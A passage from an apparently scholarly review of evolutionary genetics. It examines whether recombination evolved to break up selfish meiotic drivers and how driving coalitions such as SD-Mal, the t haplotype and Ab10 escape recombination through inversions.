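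However, there are more unlinked loci than linked ones. Suppose that there is no crossing over, that a genome has n chromosomes of equal size, and that suppressors are equally likely to arise at any locus. Then more of the established suppressors come from unlinked loci than from linked ones if 2(n−1)δ > 1. For a weak driver with δ = 0.05, this requires more than 11 chromosomes. The table compares this driver with a stronger one (δ = 0.4). That value is about right for a driver that enters 90% of sperm and has no effect in eggs, since it is the average of 0.8 in males and 0 in females.

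| Chromosomes in a set | Loci unlinked to the driver | Suppressors from unlinked loci, δ = 0.05 | Suppressors from unlinked loci, δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 17% | 62% |
| 11 | 91% | 50% | 89% |
| 23 | 96% | 69% | 95% |

Crossing over shifts the balance towards unlinked loci, because it loosens the linkage between the driver and most genes on its chromosome. At r = 0.25, a suppressor of the weak driver has a probability of spreading of about 0.005, only twice that of an unlinked one. A fitness penalty for suppression shifts the balance back towards linked loci. If suppressing the weak driver reduces fitness by 0.2%, no unlinked suppressor can spread, since its advantage without the penalty is only 0.125%, but a tightly linked one still has a probability of about 0.023.

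Leigh's majority thus exists, and in Veller's model all of its members gain by stopping drive, but each gains little. *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact* is right that unlinked genes which restore fairness always increase, in the sense that their expected frequency rises. But when the driver is weak and the species has few chromosomes, the suppressor that becomes established will probably come from the driver's own chromosome. Against strong drivers, which distort inheritance the most, unlinked genes supply most of the suppression, even in a species with three chromosomes.

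Some drivers are suppressed only by unlinked genes. A driving X chromosome competes with the Y, but in many species the Y carries few genes or is missing. A suppressor on the driving X would reduce its own transmission, so Veller expects suppression in these species to come from elsewhere in the genome. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* reports that *Drosophila simulans* has a suppressor of a driving X on one of its autosomes, the chromosomes other than X and Y.

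### When unlinked genes gain from unfairness

Unlinked genes benefit from being in fit offspring, and fair segregation does not always help with this. It does in Eshel's model because he assumed that transmission is the same in both sexes. Úbeda and Haig dropped this assumption. In their survey of systems with biased transmission, they found none in which the bias was the same in males and females.

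Úbeda and Haig then considered a locus where heterozygotes are fitter than either homozygote. Fair segregation keeps producing the less fit homozygotes. If one allele went into all the sperm and the other into all the eggs, every offspring would be a heterozygote. They showed that unlinked modifiers can move a population towards this arrangement, and that it is stable once reached. At least 57 species of flowering plants, in seven genera, have such a system. Selection towards it is weak unless an allele's effect depends on which parent it came from, so this may be no great threat to Mendel's rule in general. But they concluded that biologists do not fully understand what maintains fair segregation in most organisms.

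A second exception is that, in the models of Haig's 2010 paper, unlinked modifiers change the pattern of crossing over in ways that strengthen drive. Brandvain and Coop found the opposite and attributed the difference to how drive causes harm. In their model, the driver lowers the viability of the individuals that carry it, so an unlinked gene benefits from avoiding it. In Haig's, the harm depends on which products of a single meiosis share an allele, and a change in crossing over can reduce the immediate loss of eggs or spores while making the driver more common. The fourth premise therefore applies more securely to killers that harm their carriers, such as the killer-target systems of the previous section, than to drive in general.

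### How strong the selection is

Even where selection favours more recombination, it may be too weak to matter. By the formulas above, the excess transmission is proportional to 1−2r, so an unlinked modifier that raises r between a killer and its target from 0.01 to 0.02 in the sex in which killing occurs removes about 2% of the drive. Veller found that a partial suppressor's advantage is proportional to how much of the drive it suppresses, so the modifier should have roughly 2% of the advantage of a complete suppressor.

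For the weak driver, that is an advantage of 0.0025% per generation. In a population of 10,000, a modifier allele with this advantage would have a probability of about 0.00008 of eventually replacing the alternatives, compared with 0.00005 for an allele with no effect. If the advantage stayed constant, the modifier would take around 180,000 generations to spread from 1% to 50% of the population. A complete suppressor would take about 3,700 generations, and once it had spread, the modifier would no longer have an advantage.

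With a strong driver (δ = 0.4 and lethal homozygotes), the same modifier has an advantage of roughly 0.16%, enough to matter in a population of 10,000. It would take about 3,000 generations to reach 50%, while a complete suppressor would take only about 60. These are rough, order-of-magnitude figures, because they treat the coalition as a single driver at equilibrium and count only the modifier's immediate effect. A suppressor also has to arise before it can spread, whereas alleles that affect crossing over may already be present. Still, selection to suppress a particular driver is about 50 times stronger than selection for one extra percentage point of recombination.

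Modifiers also have side effects. Hey (1998) argues in *Selfish Genes, Pleiotropy and the Origin of Recombination* that mutations that alter only recombination are probably rare, because changes in proteins that act on DNA tend to affect several processes. A side effect that lowered fitness by 0.01 per cent would be four times as large as the gain from breaking up the weak driver.

The selection is also temporary unless the driver persists at an intermediate frequency, a distinction Haig makes in his models. Once a driver has replaced all the other alleles, extra recombination no longer weakens it. *Segregation Distorter* persists alongside other alleles because flies with two copies suffer most of the harm. Where drivers come and go quickly, selection for more recombination lasts only if new ones keep arising.

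Feldman, Otto and Christiansen (1996), in *Population Genetic Perspectives on the Evolution of Recombination*, report that selection usually favours less recombination near an equilibrium at which several alleles persist in linkage disequilibrium. A killer and its partner at a stable frequency fit that description, which seems to contradict the fourth premise, but the two cases probably differ in why the alleles occur together. In the usual models, fitness differences between individuals maintain the association, and a parent that has survived to reproduce tends to have a good combination that recombination would spoil. Drive associates the killer with resistance even though the pair harms organisms, so an unlinked gene benefits when recombination separates them.

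An allele that raised crossing over throughout the genome would separate killers from their partners, but it would also break up combinations that benefit the organism. Deborah Charlesworth, in *The status of supergenes in the 21st century*, writes that models often predict selection for lower recombination, including in many natural situations where the effect of one gene depends on another. A modifier that acts mainly near a driver would avoid most of this harm but give little protection against drivers elsewhere.

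### Other reasons for recombination

A crossover holds the two chromosomes of a pair together until the cell pulls them apart. Without one, eggs and sperm are more likely to receive the wrong number of chromosomes. Most species need at least one crossover per pair, according to *Independent genetic basis of meiotic crossover positioning and interference in domestic pigs*. Female silkworms are an exception because they connect their chromosomes in another way, and *Meiosis through three centuries* takes this as a sign that shuffling genes is the more important reason for crossing over.

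Recombination can be useful even without selfish genes. A beneficial mutation may arise on a chromosome with several harmful ones, and without recombination it can spread only if they do. Otto and Barton showed in 1997 that this interference between linked loci favours alleles that increase recombination, because such alleles more often end up on chromosomes with good combinations. Hey's simulations gave the same result for mutations that affected only recombination. This explanation requires only that selection acts at several linked loci at once, which is much more common than a persistent driver. Barton (2010) adds that the advantage is substantial only when a lot of variation is under selection, and Hey expects selection on any one modifier to be weak here too. Since selection is weak under both explanations, wider scope is a better reason to prefer this one to Haig and Grafen's.

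Crossing over also accounts for only a small part of the shuffling in most organisms. *Meiosis through three centuries* cites a calculation that in humans the independent assortment of whole chromosomes contributes about 30 times as much shuffling as crossing over. A killer is therefore separated from a randomly placed partner mostly by the division of the genome into chromosomes. Crossing over is needed when the partners are on the same chromosome, as they are in nearly all the coalitions that have a chance of spreading.

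### Effect and evolved function

Haig and Grafen make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that recombination hinders selfish coalitions, which the models and crosses described earlier support directly. The second is that recombination exists, or is as frequent as it is, because genes that increased it spread by hindering such coalitions. This historical claim is true only if drive raised recombination above the level that the other causes would have produced.

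Rates of recombination can evolve. Haig points to *PRDM9*, a gene that determines where many crossovers occur in mice and humans. It has changed so fast that the human and chimpanzee versions no longer bind to each other's sites. Recombination could therefore evolve in response to drive, but many other kinds of selection could have caused the changes in *PRDM9*.

Differences between the sexes might provide a test, since most drivers act in only one sex. Brandvain and Coop predict that drive in egg formation should make female recombination evolve quickly, particularly near centromeres. Females do recombine relatively more than males near centromeres in humans, dogs, mice and several fish, though opossums are an exception. But drivers can favour either more or less recombination, depending on the stage of meiosis they exploit. Haig warns that one could explain any pattern of crossovers by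 choosing suitable locations for drivers, so the theory can't be tested without data on real drivers. *Variation in recombination frequency and distribution across eukaryotes* reports no consensus on why the sexes differ.

Fruit flies do not fit the historical claim well. *Segregation Distorter* kills sperm, so crossing over in males would immediately reduce its transmission, yet *Drosophila melanogaster* males have no crossing over. The prevailing explanation is that selection against recombination between the X and Y chromosomes also stopped it on the other chromosomes. Whatever the cause, selection due to sperm killers has not been strong enough to restore it.

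Recombination would protect the genome even without any such history. Suppose that each pair of chromosomes has exactly one crossover, for purely mechanical reasons, and that it is equally likely to fall anywhere. Two loci separated by a fraction x of the chromosome's length then have r = x/2, because a crossover between them produces new combinations in only half of the gametes. Consider again the killer that destroys 80% of sensitive gametes and reduces its carriers' offspring by 20%. If it drives in both sexes, its partner must be within half a chromosome's length for the pair to spread from rarity. That distance falls to an eighth of the chromosome's length if the killer drives in one sex but reduces offspring in both.

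## Uncertainty about partners during meiosis

Haig and Grafen's second argument applies to a single selfish allele, even without a coalition. Such an allele can gain by harming cells that carry its rival, the other allele at the same locus, but only if something distinguishes those cells from the ones that carry its own copies. One possible cue is position, because meiosis produces four cells in a fixed pattern. Crossing over makes it harder to predict from position which cells carry which allele.

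### Sisters and cousins

Before meiosis a cell duplicates its DNA, so each chromosome consists of two identical copies joined at the centromere. The first division sends the two chromosomes of a pair into different cells. The second division separates the two copies of each chromosome, which makes four products. In most male animals all four become sperm. In females only one becomes an egg, and the rest goes into small cells called polar bodies, which die. Haig calls two products sisters if they separated at the second division and cousins if they separated at the first. Each product therefore has one sister and two cousins.

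A parent might carry a driver, D, and an ordinary allele, d. If no crossover occurs between the locus and the centromere, both copies of D go into one cell at the first division and both copies of d go into the other. Sisters then carry the same allele, and cousins carry different ones. If one crossover occurs there, each chromosome ends up with one copy of D and one of d, and the two alleles separate only at the second division. Each product's sister then carries the other allele, as does one of its two cousins.

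Let F be the probability that the alleles separate at the second division. Haig defines the relatedness of two products at a locus as the probability that they carry the same allele there. This is 1−F for sisters. It is F/2 for cousins, because they can match only if the alleles separate at the second division, and then only half of the time. Exactly one of the other three products carries the same allele as any given product, so average relatedness among the four is always 1/3, and F affects only whether the matching product is likely to be a sister or a cousin.

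Each further crossover exchanges one copy from each chromosome. If the copies on each chromosome match, the exchange mixes them. If they are mixed, it leaves them mixed half of the time and makes them match again the other half. An extra crossover therefore changes F to 1 − F/2, which gives the values below. These values hold if the copies involved in one crossover do not affect which copies take part in the next.

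| Crossovers between locus and centromere | F | Relatedness of sisters | Relatedness of cousins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Many | about 2/3 | about 1/3 | about 1/3 |

A locus can reach F = 2/3 with few crossovers, such as one in two-thirds of meioses and none in the rest.

### Finding the rival

An allele that harms its sister hits a rival with probability F, and an allele that harms a cousin hits one with probability 1 − F/2. F is close to 0 right beside a centromere, so both cousins almost certainly carry the rival allele there. If exactly one crossover always occurs between a locus and the centromere, F is 1 and the sister certainly carries the rival allele.

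A sister and a cousin are equally likely to carry the rival allele when F = 2/3, so a driver does no better by targeting either than by harming one of the other three products at random. Below that value the cousin is the better target, and above it the sister is. In 1993, Haig suggested that the ordinary allele was safest at F = 1/2, where the sister is equally likely to carry either allele. But a cousin then carries the rival three times in four, and in 2010 he revised the value to 2/3.

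Suppose that a driver gains s when it harms a rival and loses 1 when it harms its own copy. A rare driver that harms its sister then spreads if sF > 1−F, where F is the chance that the sister carries the rival. At F = 1 any gain is enough, while at F = 2/3 the gain must be more than half the loss. A strong enough driver still spreads at F = 2/3, because two of the other three products carry the rival. Mixing the products of many meioses protects more, because about half of a product's neighbours then carry its own allele and s must exceed 1.

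Position matters most in females, because only one product of meiosis survives and a driver can gain by moving towards the side of the cell that becomes the egg. The best-studied case is a version of maize chromosome 10 called *Ab10*. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that heterozygous plants pass *Ab10* to about 70–83% of their offspring through the egg. Proteins encoded by *Ab10* pull blocks of repeated DNA, called knobs, rapidly towards the cell's poles at the second division. This works only after a crossover has put a knobbed copy and a knobless copy on the same chromosome. Haig notes that *Ab10* also increases crossing over between itself and the centromere. This should give it more chances to drive.

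Other drivers exploit the first division. In monkeyflowers, one version of a centromere enters 98% of eggs in crosses between species and 58% in crosses within a species, according to *Natural variation modifies centromere-proximal meiotic crossover frequency and segregation distortion* (Gorringe, Topp and colleagues, 2025).

Haig and Grafen's argument may also bear on why meiosis has two divisions. If a cell divided once without first duplicating its DNA, there would be only two products, and a gene in one would always have its rival in the other. *A meiotic mystery* mentions protection against "sister killer" genes as a suggested reason why recombination follows duplication. It also gives a mechanical reason. Crossovers can hold a pair of chromosomes together only if the copies of each chromosome stick to each other, and duplication creates that attachment. The mechanical explanation doesn't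 require selfish genes, so the two divisions alone are weak evidence for the defensive explanation.

Even with crossing over, a killer can do well if it acts between the two meiotic divisions. Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, modelled an unlinked suppressor that blocks the killer only inside its own cell. In a parent with one copy of each, the killer and suppressor may enter the same cell at the first division, and then no cell dies. Otherwise they enter opposite cells, and the killer destroys the cell with the suppressor. The suppressor therefore loses copies whenever killing occurs in such a parent. A suppressor that disables both the killer's poison and its antidote cannot spread, but one that disables only the poison can spread once the killer has reached equilibrium. In their analysis, crossing over does not change these basic results.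 They predict that long-lived killers tend to act between the two divisions, but experiments have not yet established when most of these killers act.

### Why two models disagree

Unlinked modifiers of crossing over spread by weakening drive in Brandvain and Coop's model, but in Haig's model they can spread by strengthening it.

In Brandvain and Coop's model, a driver that acts at the first division enters a share α of eggs when the alleles separate at that division, and half of them when the alleles separate at the second. If F is the probability that they separate at the second, the driver's overall share is α(1−F) + F/2, which falls as F rises. If drive is complete and occurs in both sexes, and homozygotes for the driver die, the driver's frequency settles at 1−F. Raising F from 0.25 to 0.30 then lowers that frequency from 75% to 70%, and the share of offspring that die from 56% to 49%.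 An unlinked modifier that raises F spreads because more of its copies end up in offspring without the driver. If the driver acts at the second division, unlinked modifiers that lower F spread instead.

To illustrate Haig's model with numbers, suppose a driver harms its sister. If the sister carries the ordinary allele, the driver gains 0.6 and the ordinary allele loses 0.8. If the sister also carries the driver, both lose 1, while two sisters with the ordinary allele lose nothing. An unlinked gene is equally likely to be in any of the four products of a heterozygote, so it loses 0.1 on average when sisters carry different alleles and 0.5 when they carry the same one. A modifier that raises F makes sisters differ more often, which reduces this average loss. The modifier therefore spreads, even though it also gives the driver more chances to exploit the ordinary allele.

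| | F = 0.8 | F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in a heterozygote's products | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Driver's frequency at equilibrium | 44% | 61% |
| Average loss in the whole population | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The modifier gains immediately in heterozygotes, but the population ends up worse off because the driver becomes more common.

The results differ because the harm occurs at different stages. In Haig's model, it affects the products of meiosis, so a change in crossing over can save some of them immediately. In Brandvain and Coop's model, it affects individuals that later inherit the driver, so changing F saves no eggs, and an unlinked gene can benefit only by avoiding the driver. Brandvain and Coop conclude that the right model depends on how a given driver does its damage.

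The evidence on female drivers mostly fits Brandvain and Coop's assumption. Maize plants with two copies of *Ab10* produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen. In humans, some fused chromosomes drive through the egg but persist only briefly because they harm males, according to *Scrambling eggs toasts meiotic drive* (2011), a blog post about the model. In both cases, the driver harms individuals that carry it.

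Human chromosome 16 may be an exception. Haig reports that a third of all trisomies (cases of an extra chromosome) detected at miscarriage come from errors in separating this chromosome at the first meiotic division in the mother, and he considers it a strong candidate for drive by centromeres. Such errors harm the egg directly, as in his model. But his result also requires that the products of meiosis are harmed less in a heterozygote, where the driver is paired with its rival, than in a homozygote, where it is paired with its own copy. If competition between unequal centromeres causes the errors, the reverse seems more likely.

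### What sex differences can decide

A change in F affects drive only in the meiosis where the change occurs, so drive in females should select on female crossing over. In many species, females have a relatively high crossover rate near centromeres, which seems to support this. This pattern is also hard to explain mechanically, because crossovers so close to the centromere are thought to do little to hold chromosomes together and can cause errors.

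But as Brandvain and Coop point out, the pattern could arise whether a higher female rate is a defence against drive or a product of it. Selection may have favoured unlinked modifiers that raise female crossing over because this weakens drivers that act at the first division. Or it may have favoured modifiers linked to drivers that act at the second division, because more crossing over strengthens those drivers. To tell which, researchers would need to find the drivers and the modifiers and check whether they are linked.

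Johnston, Huisman and colleagues (2017), in *A High-Density Linkage Map Reveals Sexual Dimorphism in Recombination Landscapes*, traced crossovers in 1,355 gametes from wild red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. The female crossover rate was two to five times the male rate near centromeres, but the sexes hardly differed along most of the rest of the chromosome. The female excess was greatest on six chromosomes that must have acquired new centromeres after older chromosomes split. In cattle and sheep, males have the higher rate near centromeres.

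The defensive explanation roughly predicts this, because new centromeres might be especially prone to drive. However, Johnston and colleagues found no biased transmission near the centromeres. Drive could have occurred in the past and stopped. They also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve drive, which is that the DNA features that normally suppress crossing over around a centromere may not yet have evolved at the new ones.

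Some sex differences in recombination may have more to do with males than with females. *Sex Differences in Recombination in Sticklebacks* reports 1.64 times as much crossing over in females as in males, measured by genetic map length. Male crossovers were concentrated at the chromosome ends, and female ones were spread much more evenly. The female-to-male ratio near the centromere could therefore be high because something shifted male crossovers away from it. One possible cause is selection on sperm or pollen, which could favour keeping good combinations of alleles together. In plants, the female excess is smaller in species that self-fertilise. *Variation in recombination frequency and distribution across eukaryotes* presents this as support for selection on gametes, but Brandvain and Coop note that drive would predict it too, because drive needs heterozygotes and self-fertilising plants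 have few.

In a large recent experiment, Gorringe and colleagues crossed 12 strains of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* to a reference strain and measured crossing over and transmission at all five centromeres across about three million meioses. Of the 60 combinations of strain and centromere, 49 had a higher or lower crossover rate near the centromere than the inbred reference, and 18 by their count had distorted transmission. Crossover rate and distortion were not correlated, and adding the crossover rate to a statistical model explained only about 2% of the variation in distortion.

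This counts against a simple rule that more crossing over near centromeres makes transmission fairer, but it does not cleanly test either model. The plants fertilised themselves, so the measurements combine male and female meiosis, and some of the distortion may come from pollen killers. A survey of new hybrids also cannot show which modifiers spread over many generations, which is what the models predict.

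*A high-resolution crossover landscape in Drosophila santomea reveals rapid and concerted evolution* describes earlier work on the X chromosome of another fruit fly, *Drosophila yakuba*, in which the second meiotic division preferentially put copies with a crossover into the egg rather than sister copies without one. This kind of drive can increase the recombination that offspring inherit without a conflict between a driver and a suppressor.

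### Breaking an association and hiding a target

Brandvain and Coop also modelled a driving centromere that needs a helper allele elsewhere on its chromosome. Crossing over separates the two, as it does a killer allele and its resistant partner, and crossing over in males has some effect even though the drive occurs only in females. A modifier that raised only female crossing over took about 11,400 generations to spread from 0.1% to 95% of the population. One that raised only male crossing over also spread, but took more than ten times as long. In their model without a helper, the rate of crossing over in males made no difference.

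Separating allies has a lasting effect. A centromere separated from its helper in a male is still without it when his daughters make eggs. Hiding a driver's rival works only within a single meiosis, and in the next one the driver is as likely to find its rival as before.

More crossing over also does not always hide a target better. Any increase in r up to 1/2 between a killer and its partner weakens their coalition. But if a locus that never had a crossover between it and its centromere now always has exactly one, F goes from 0 to 1. The rival is then certain to be in the sister, though no longer in both cousins. Unpredictable variation in the number of crossovers from one meiosis to the next protects the ordinary allele.

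Making a rival's position uncertain does not protect it from a driver that can recognise it directly. *Segregation Distorter* disables sperm with long *Responder* repeats, whichever division separated those repeats from the killer, so crossing over can stop it only by separating the killer from its resistant partner. If a driver relies on position and needs no partner, crossing over can weaken it only by making its rival's position less predictable. Crossing over cannot do this if the driver is the centromere itself, because F is always 0 there and rival centromeres always separate at the first division.

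## How selfish coalitions escape recombination

The third premise, that recombination separates partners faster than drive can favour them, assumes that the recombination fraction between the partners is fixed. But this fraction can evolve, and mutations that lower it are favoured if they arise on the coalition's own copy of the chromosome. The most effective are inversions, in which a stretch of chromosome breaks at both ends and rejoins the wrong way round. Many of the best-studied selfish coalitions, in flies, mice, maize and fungi, have inversions. If drive regularly favours mutations that stop recombination, the third premise may hold for a coalition only until such a mutation appears.

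### What an inversion does

When an individual has one normal and one inverted copy of a chromosome, the matching segments can line up only if the chromosomes form a loop. *Supergene origin and maintenance in Atlantic cod* explains that a single crossover inside the loop produces chromosomes with some segments duplicated and others missing. Offspring that inherit such a chromosome usually die, so nearly all survivors inherit one version or the other intact.

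An inverted chromosome can still exchange some DNA with a normal one. Two crossovers inside the inversion loop can leave both chromosomes complete. Gene conversion, in which a cell copies a short stretch of one chromosome onto the other, can also do this. Two inverted chromosomes can cross over with each other normally, which affects how long a coalition lasts.

If an inversion contains both a killer and its resistant partner, the haplotype behaves like a single locus. A supergene is a group of linked loci that are inherited almost as one unit because recombination between them is suppressed.

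Crossing over breaks up an ordinary copy of the coalition in a fraction r of a heterozygote's gametes, whereas an inverted copy stays whole. If homozygotes die, every breeding carrier is a heterozygote, so when r is 0.01, inverted copies gain about 1% a generation on ordinary ones. By comparison, the unlinked modifier considered earlier, which raises r from 0.01 to 0.02, had an advantage of about 0.16% for a strong driver with lethal homozygotes. The inversion's advantage is larger if the partners are further apart.

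Haig therefore describes a race between modifiers that raise r and inversions. If modifiers raise r far enough first, drive weakens and an inversion would have little advantage. If an inversion appears first, extra crossovers in the region mostly produce unbalanced chromosomes, and the modifiers lose their advantage. Modifiers may already be present when a coalition arises, but selection on them is weak. An inversion spreads faster, but it is a rare mutation and must arise on a chromosome that carries the whole coalition, with a break on each side of it.

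Having to wait for a mutation also limits which coalitions an inversion can rescue. A killer and partner whose r is above the threshold become rarer from the start. The pair in the earlier example with r = 0.3 would lose half its copies in about ten generations, and an inversion would have to arise in that time. More likely, a tightly linked pair spreads first and inversions later attach helpers from further away.

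### *SD-Mal* in African fruit flies

*SD-Mal*, the main African version of *Segregation Distorter*, has a tightly linked core of this kind and two overlapping inversions further along one arm. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues assembled the DNA sequence of one such chromosome and inferred from the arrangement of its segments that an inversion of 4.2 million DNA letters came first, and that a second, 6.8 million letters long and nearer the centromere, later overlapped it.

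Females that had *SD-Mal* opposite a chromosome with visible markers had much less crossing over than females without *SD-Mal*. In their 1,820 scored offspring, the interval that contains the killer, the centromere and part of the inversions was 11.8 centimorgans long, compared with 26.6 in females without *SD-Mal*. Over short distances, one centimorgan means that 1% of gametes are recombinant. The next interval, from inside the inversions to a marker near the end of the arm, was 1.8 centimorgans long instead of 23.2. More than half of that second interval would normally lie beyond the inversions, so the inversions suppress crossing over well outside the inverted DNA.

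The earlier crosses showed that *SD-Mal* needs an unidentified helper as well as its killer. To locate the helper, the researchers tested 71 recombinant chromosomes that had kept the killer and the inversions but lost some of the DNA beyond them. All 71 still drove strongly, and so did two recombinants with crossovers within 100,000 DNA letters of the inversions' outer end. The helper is therefore almost certainly inside the inversions or right beside them. The researchers suggest that the first inversion captured the helper and the second linked it more tightly to the rest of the coalition. Neither inversion contains the killer, so crossing over can still separate it from the helper.

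The same team compared nine *SD-Mal* chromosomes from Zambia with ordinary ones. The nine were nearly identical from the killer gene to almost three million DNA letters beyond the inversions, a stretch that covers more than half of the chromosome. Some uniformity is expected because only about 1.5% of Zambian second chromosomes are *SD-Mal*, but the nine varied even less than that frequency predicts. The data best fitted simulations in which all *SD-Mal* chromosomes descended from one that began to spread roughly 1,300 to 1,600 years ago. Simulations in which *SD-Mal* had long stayed at a stable frequency fitted much less well, although some of the tests did not rule this out. *SD-Mal* has become the most common version of *Segregation Distorter* in Africa, but *Segregation Distorter* itself is still uncommon there.

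### The sex-ratio chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*

Driving X chromosomes often have inversions too, which may keep the driver together with other genes on the X that strengthen the drive. Females have two X chromosomes, so crossing over in females could otherwise separate these genes from the driver. The driver's target is on the Y, and in flies the X and Y do not cross over. According to *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation*, any factor on the X can therefore drive against any target on the Y without the risk of forming a suicide haplotype.

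The sex-ratio chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* is an X chromosome with three separate inversions on one arm, called basal, medial and terminal in order from the centromere. Males that carry it have almost only daughters. Fuller, Koury and colleagues (2020), in *Extensive Recombination Suppression and Epistatic Selection*, tried to separate the terminal inversion from the other two. The stretch between the medial and terminal inversions is 6.6 million letters of uninverted DNA, and crossovers are frequent there in females with two ordinary X chromosomes.

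Among about 10,000 sons of females with one sex-ratio chromosome, the team found only 12 recombinants (0.12%), all with the terminal inversion alone. After screening more than 10,000 further males, they had both types of recombinant and could measure how each affected the sex of a male's offspring.

| Father's X chromosome | Daughters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 33–55% |
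| Terminal inversion only | 43% | 36–50% |
| Basal and medial inversions only | 62% | 50–73% |
| All three inversions | 97% | 91–99% |

The terminal inversion on its own does not drive. The basal and medial inversions together probably drive weakly, as earlier reports on recombinants from the wild suggested, although the interval is wide enough to include almost no drive. Strong drive seems to need at least two genes, one in each half of the chromosome arm. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the basal and medial inversions are about 800,000 years old and the terminal one about 100,000 years younger. These ages fit the idea that a weak driver came first and was later strengthened by a distant gene.

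This coalition depends heavily on its inversions. Suppose that males carrying the complete chromosome produce 97% daughters and have as many offspring as other males, and that the chromosome does no other harm. While the combination is rare, it spreads only if r between its two parts in females is below 0.32. Fuller and colleagues measured an r of 0.42 between markers for the two halves on ordinary chromosomes. The genes may be somewhat closer together than the markers, but the uninverted gap alone is 40 to 50 centimorgans, which corresponds to an r of at least 0.33. Without the inversions, recombination would therefore break up the combination faster than drive could spread it. With r below 0.01, the combination would grow by about 26% a generation.

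Fuller and colleagues also argued that natural selection must remove recombinants. Even at a recombination rate of 0.12%, the association between the inversions should halve in 577 generations, yet surveys of more than 26,000 wild X chromosomes had found only five recombinants. To explain this with a simple model, they had to assume that recombinants were 32% or 65% less fit than ordinary chromosomes, depending on the type of recombinant.

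One member of the team, Koury, later withdrew this conclusion in *Mitotic exchange in female germline stem cells* (2022), which repeated the experiment with females kept singly and scored daughters as well as sons. The repeat found 92 recombinants among 11,808 offspring (0.78%). They came in clusters, with 17 females producing at least 59 of them. Crossovers during meiosis occur independently in each egg, so the clusters indicate that most exchanges took place earlier, in stem cells that each give rise to many eggs.

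Koury found the recombinant with only the basal and medial inversions in 20 daughters but just one son. The exchanges were probably unequal and deleted some DNA, which would harm sons more because they have no second X to make up for missing genes. A model that included this damage and the higher recombination rate predicted the rarity of recombinants in the wild, without any further selection for keeping the three inversions together. Alleles that nearly always occur together are therefore weaker evidence of a coalition than they appear. The drive measurements are better evidence, although a deletion might also explain part of the recombinant's weak drive.

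### Other locked haplotypes

In a related fly, *Drosophila recens*, a complex set of inversions prevents any recombination in females between the driving X chromosome and ordinary ones. *Chromosome-wide linkage disequilibrium as a consequence of meiotic drive* (Dyer and Jaenike, 2007) compared the two kinds at many loci. The ordinary X chromosomes varied a great deal, but the driving ones all had essentially the same haplotype across at least 130 centimorgans, a distance over which ordinary chromosomes would average more than one crossover per meiosis. Dyer and Jaenike presume that the haplotype contains several interacting drive genes, but one cannot tell from this pattern alone how many there are or where they lie.

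The coalition's members are clearer in the mouse *t* haplotype. It covers about 40 million DNA letters of chromosome 17, and Presgraves and colleagues count five inversions in it. Males with one copy pass it to as many as 99% of their offspring, according to *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*. They produce equal numbers of sperm with and without the haplotype, but the sperm without it swim vigorously but make little progress. Crosses with mice that have only part of the haplotype showed that several driver genes each strengthen the drive, and that all of them depend on one responder gene, which protects the sperm that carry it.

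Once a large region is inherited as a unit, any mutation in it that strengthens drive has an advantage. *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* describes how this can lead to increasingly complex driving mechanisms, especially if suppressors arise elsewhere in the genome.

Fungi have drivers called spore killers, which destroy the spores that do not inherit them. In the bread mould *Neurospora*, *Spore killer-2* is part of a supergene with inversions. The *Spok* killers of another fungus, *Podospora*, do not need a supergene, because a single gene makes both the poison and the antidote.

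The maize chromosome *Ab10*, which drives through the egg, includes a haplotype of about 100 million letters that differs from the normal version by two inversions and several large blocks of repeated DNA. Not all the genes in the haplotype help it. Brady, Gupta and Gent (2025), in *Conflicting Kinesin-14s in a single chromosomal drive haplotype*, used CRISPR to disable *Trkin*, one of the haplotype's two genes for motor proteins that pull on the repeats. *Trkin* did not strengthen drive or improve the plants' fitness, and it was slightly harmful when *Ab10* was paired with a normal chromosome. When *Ab10* was paired with a different, weakly driving version of chromosome 10, a working *Trkin* on either chromosome almost abolished *Ab10*'s drive. Their mathematical model suggests that the gene is unlikely to persist on *Ab10* for long, unless it has a benefit they did not test. It may be there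 only because it was inside the haplotype when recombination stopped.

### The cost of suppressing recombination

Suppressing recombination keeps harmful alleles in a haplotype along with the useful ones. If a harmful mutation arises on an ordinary chromosome, a crossover can replace it with the undamaged allele while keeping the chromosome's other genes. In a supergene, natural selection can usually remove the mutation only by removing the entire haplotype copy that carries it. Most supergenes are also rare, so slightly harmful mutations can become common among their few copies by chance. Presgraves and colleagues report an excess of such mutations in drive supergenes from monkeyflowers, fruit flies, mice and *Neurospora*.

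Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues found that *SD-Mal*'s inversions contained 69 variants that change a protein for every 100 that do not, compared with 31 per 100 in the same region of ordinary chromosomes. *SD-Mal* had also accumulated more transposable elements, pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places. Since most protein-changing mutations are slightly harmful, both results suggest that selection removes harmful mutations less effectively from *SD-Mal* than from ordinary chromosomes.

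Most locked drivers do the most harm in individuals with two copies, because those with one copy also have a normal chromosome, which can hide the effect of many broken genes. The figures below come from the studies above and from Presgraves and colleagues.

| Driver | Effect of two copies | How common |
|---|---|---|
| *SD-Mal* | Usually death, if the two copies are identical | 1.5% of second chromosomes in Zambia |
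| *D. pseudoobscura* sex-ratio chromosome | Females less viable and less fertile | 13% of X chromosomes in surveys; nearly 30% in places |
| *D. recens* driving X | Females sterile | Low |
| Mouse *t* haplotype | Death or sterility | 0 to about 30% of mice |
| Maize *Ab10* | Fewer seeds, less viable pollen | About 6% of maize lines |

Recessive damage of this sort stops a driver from replacing all other alleles. An otherwise harmless driving X that makes males father only daughters would spread until the population ran out of males. If females with two copies are sterile, and the driver does no other harm, it stops spreading once a quarter of males carry it. The damage may therefore also save the population from extinction.

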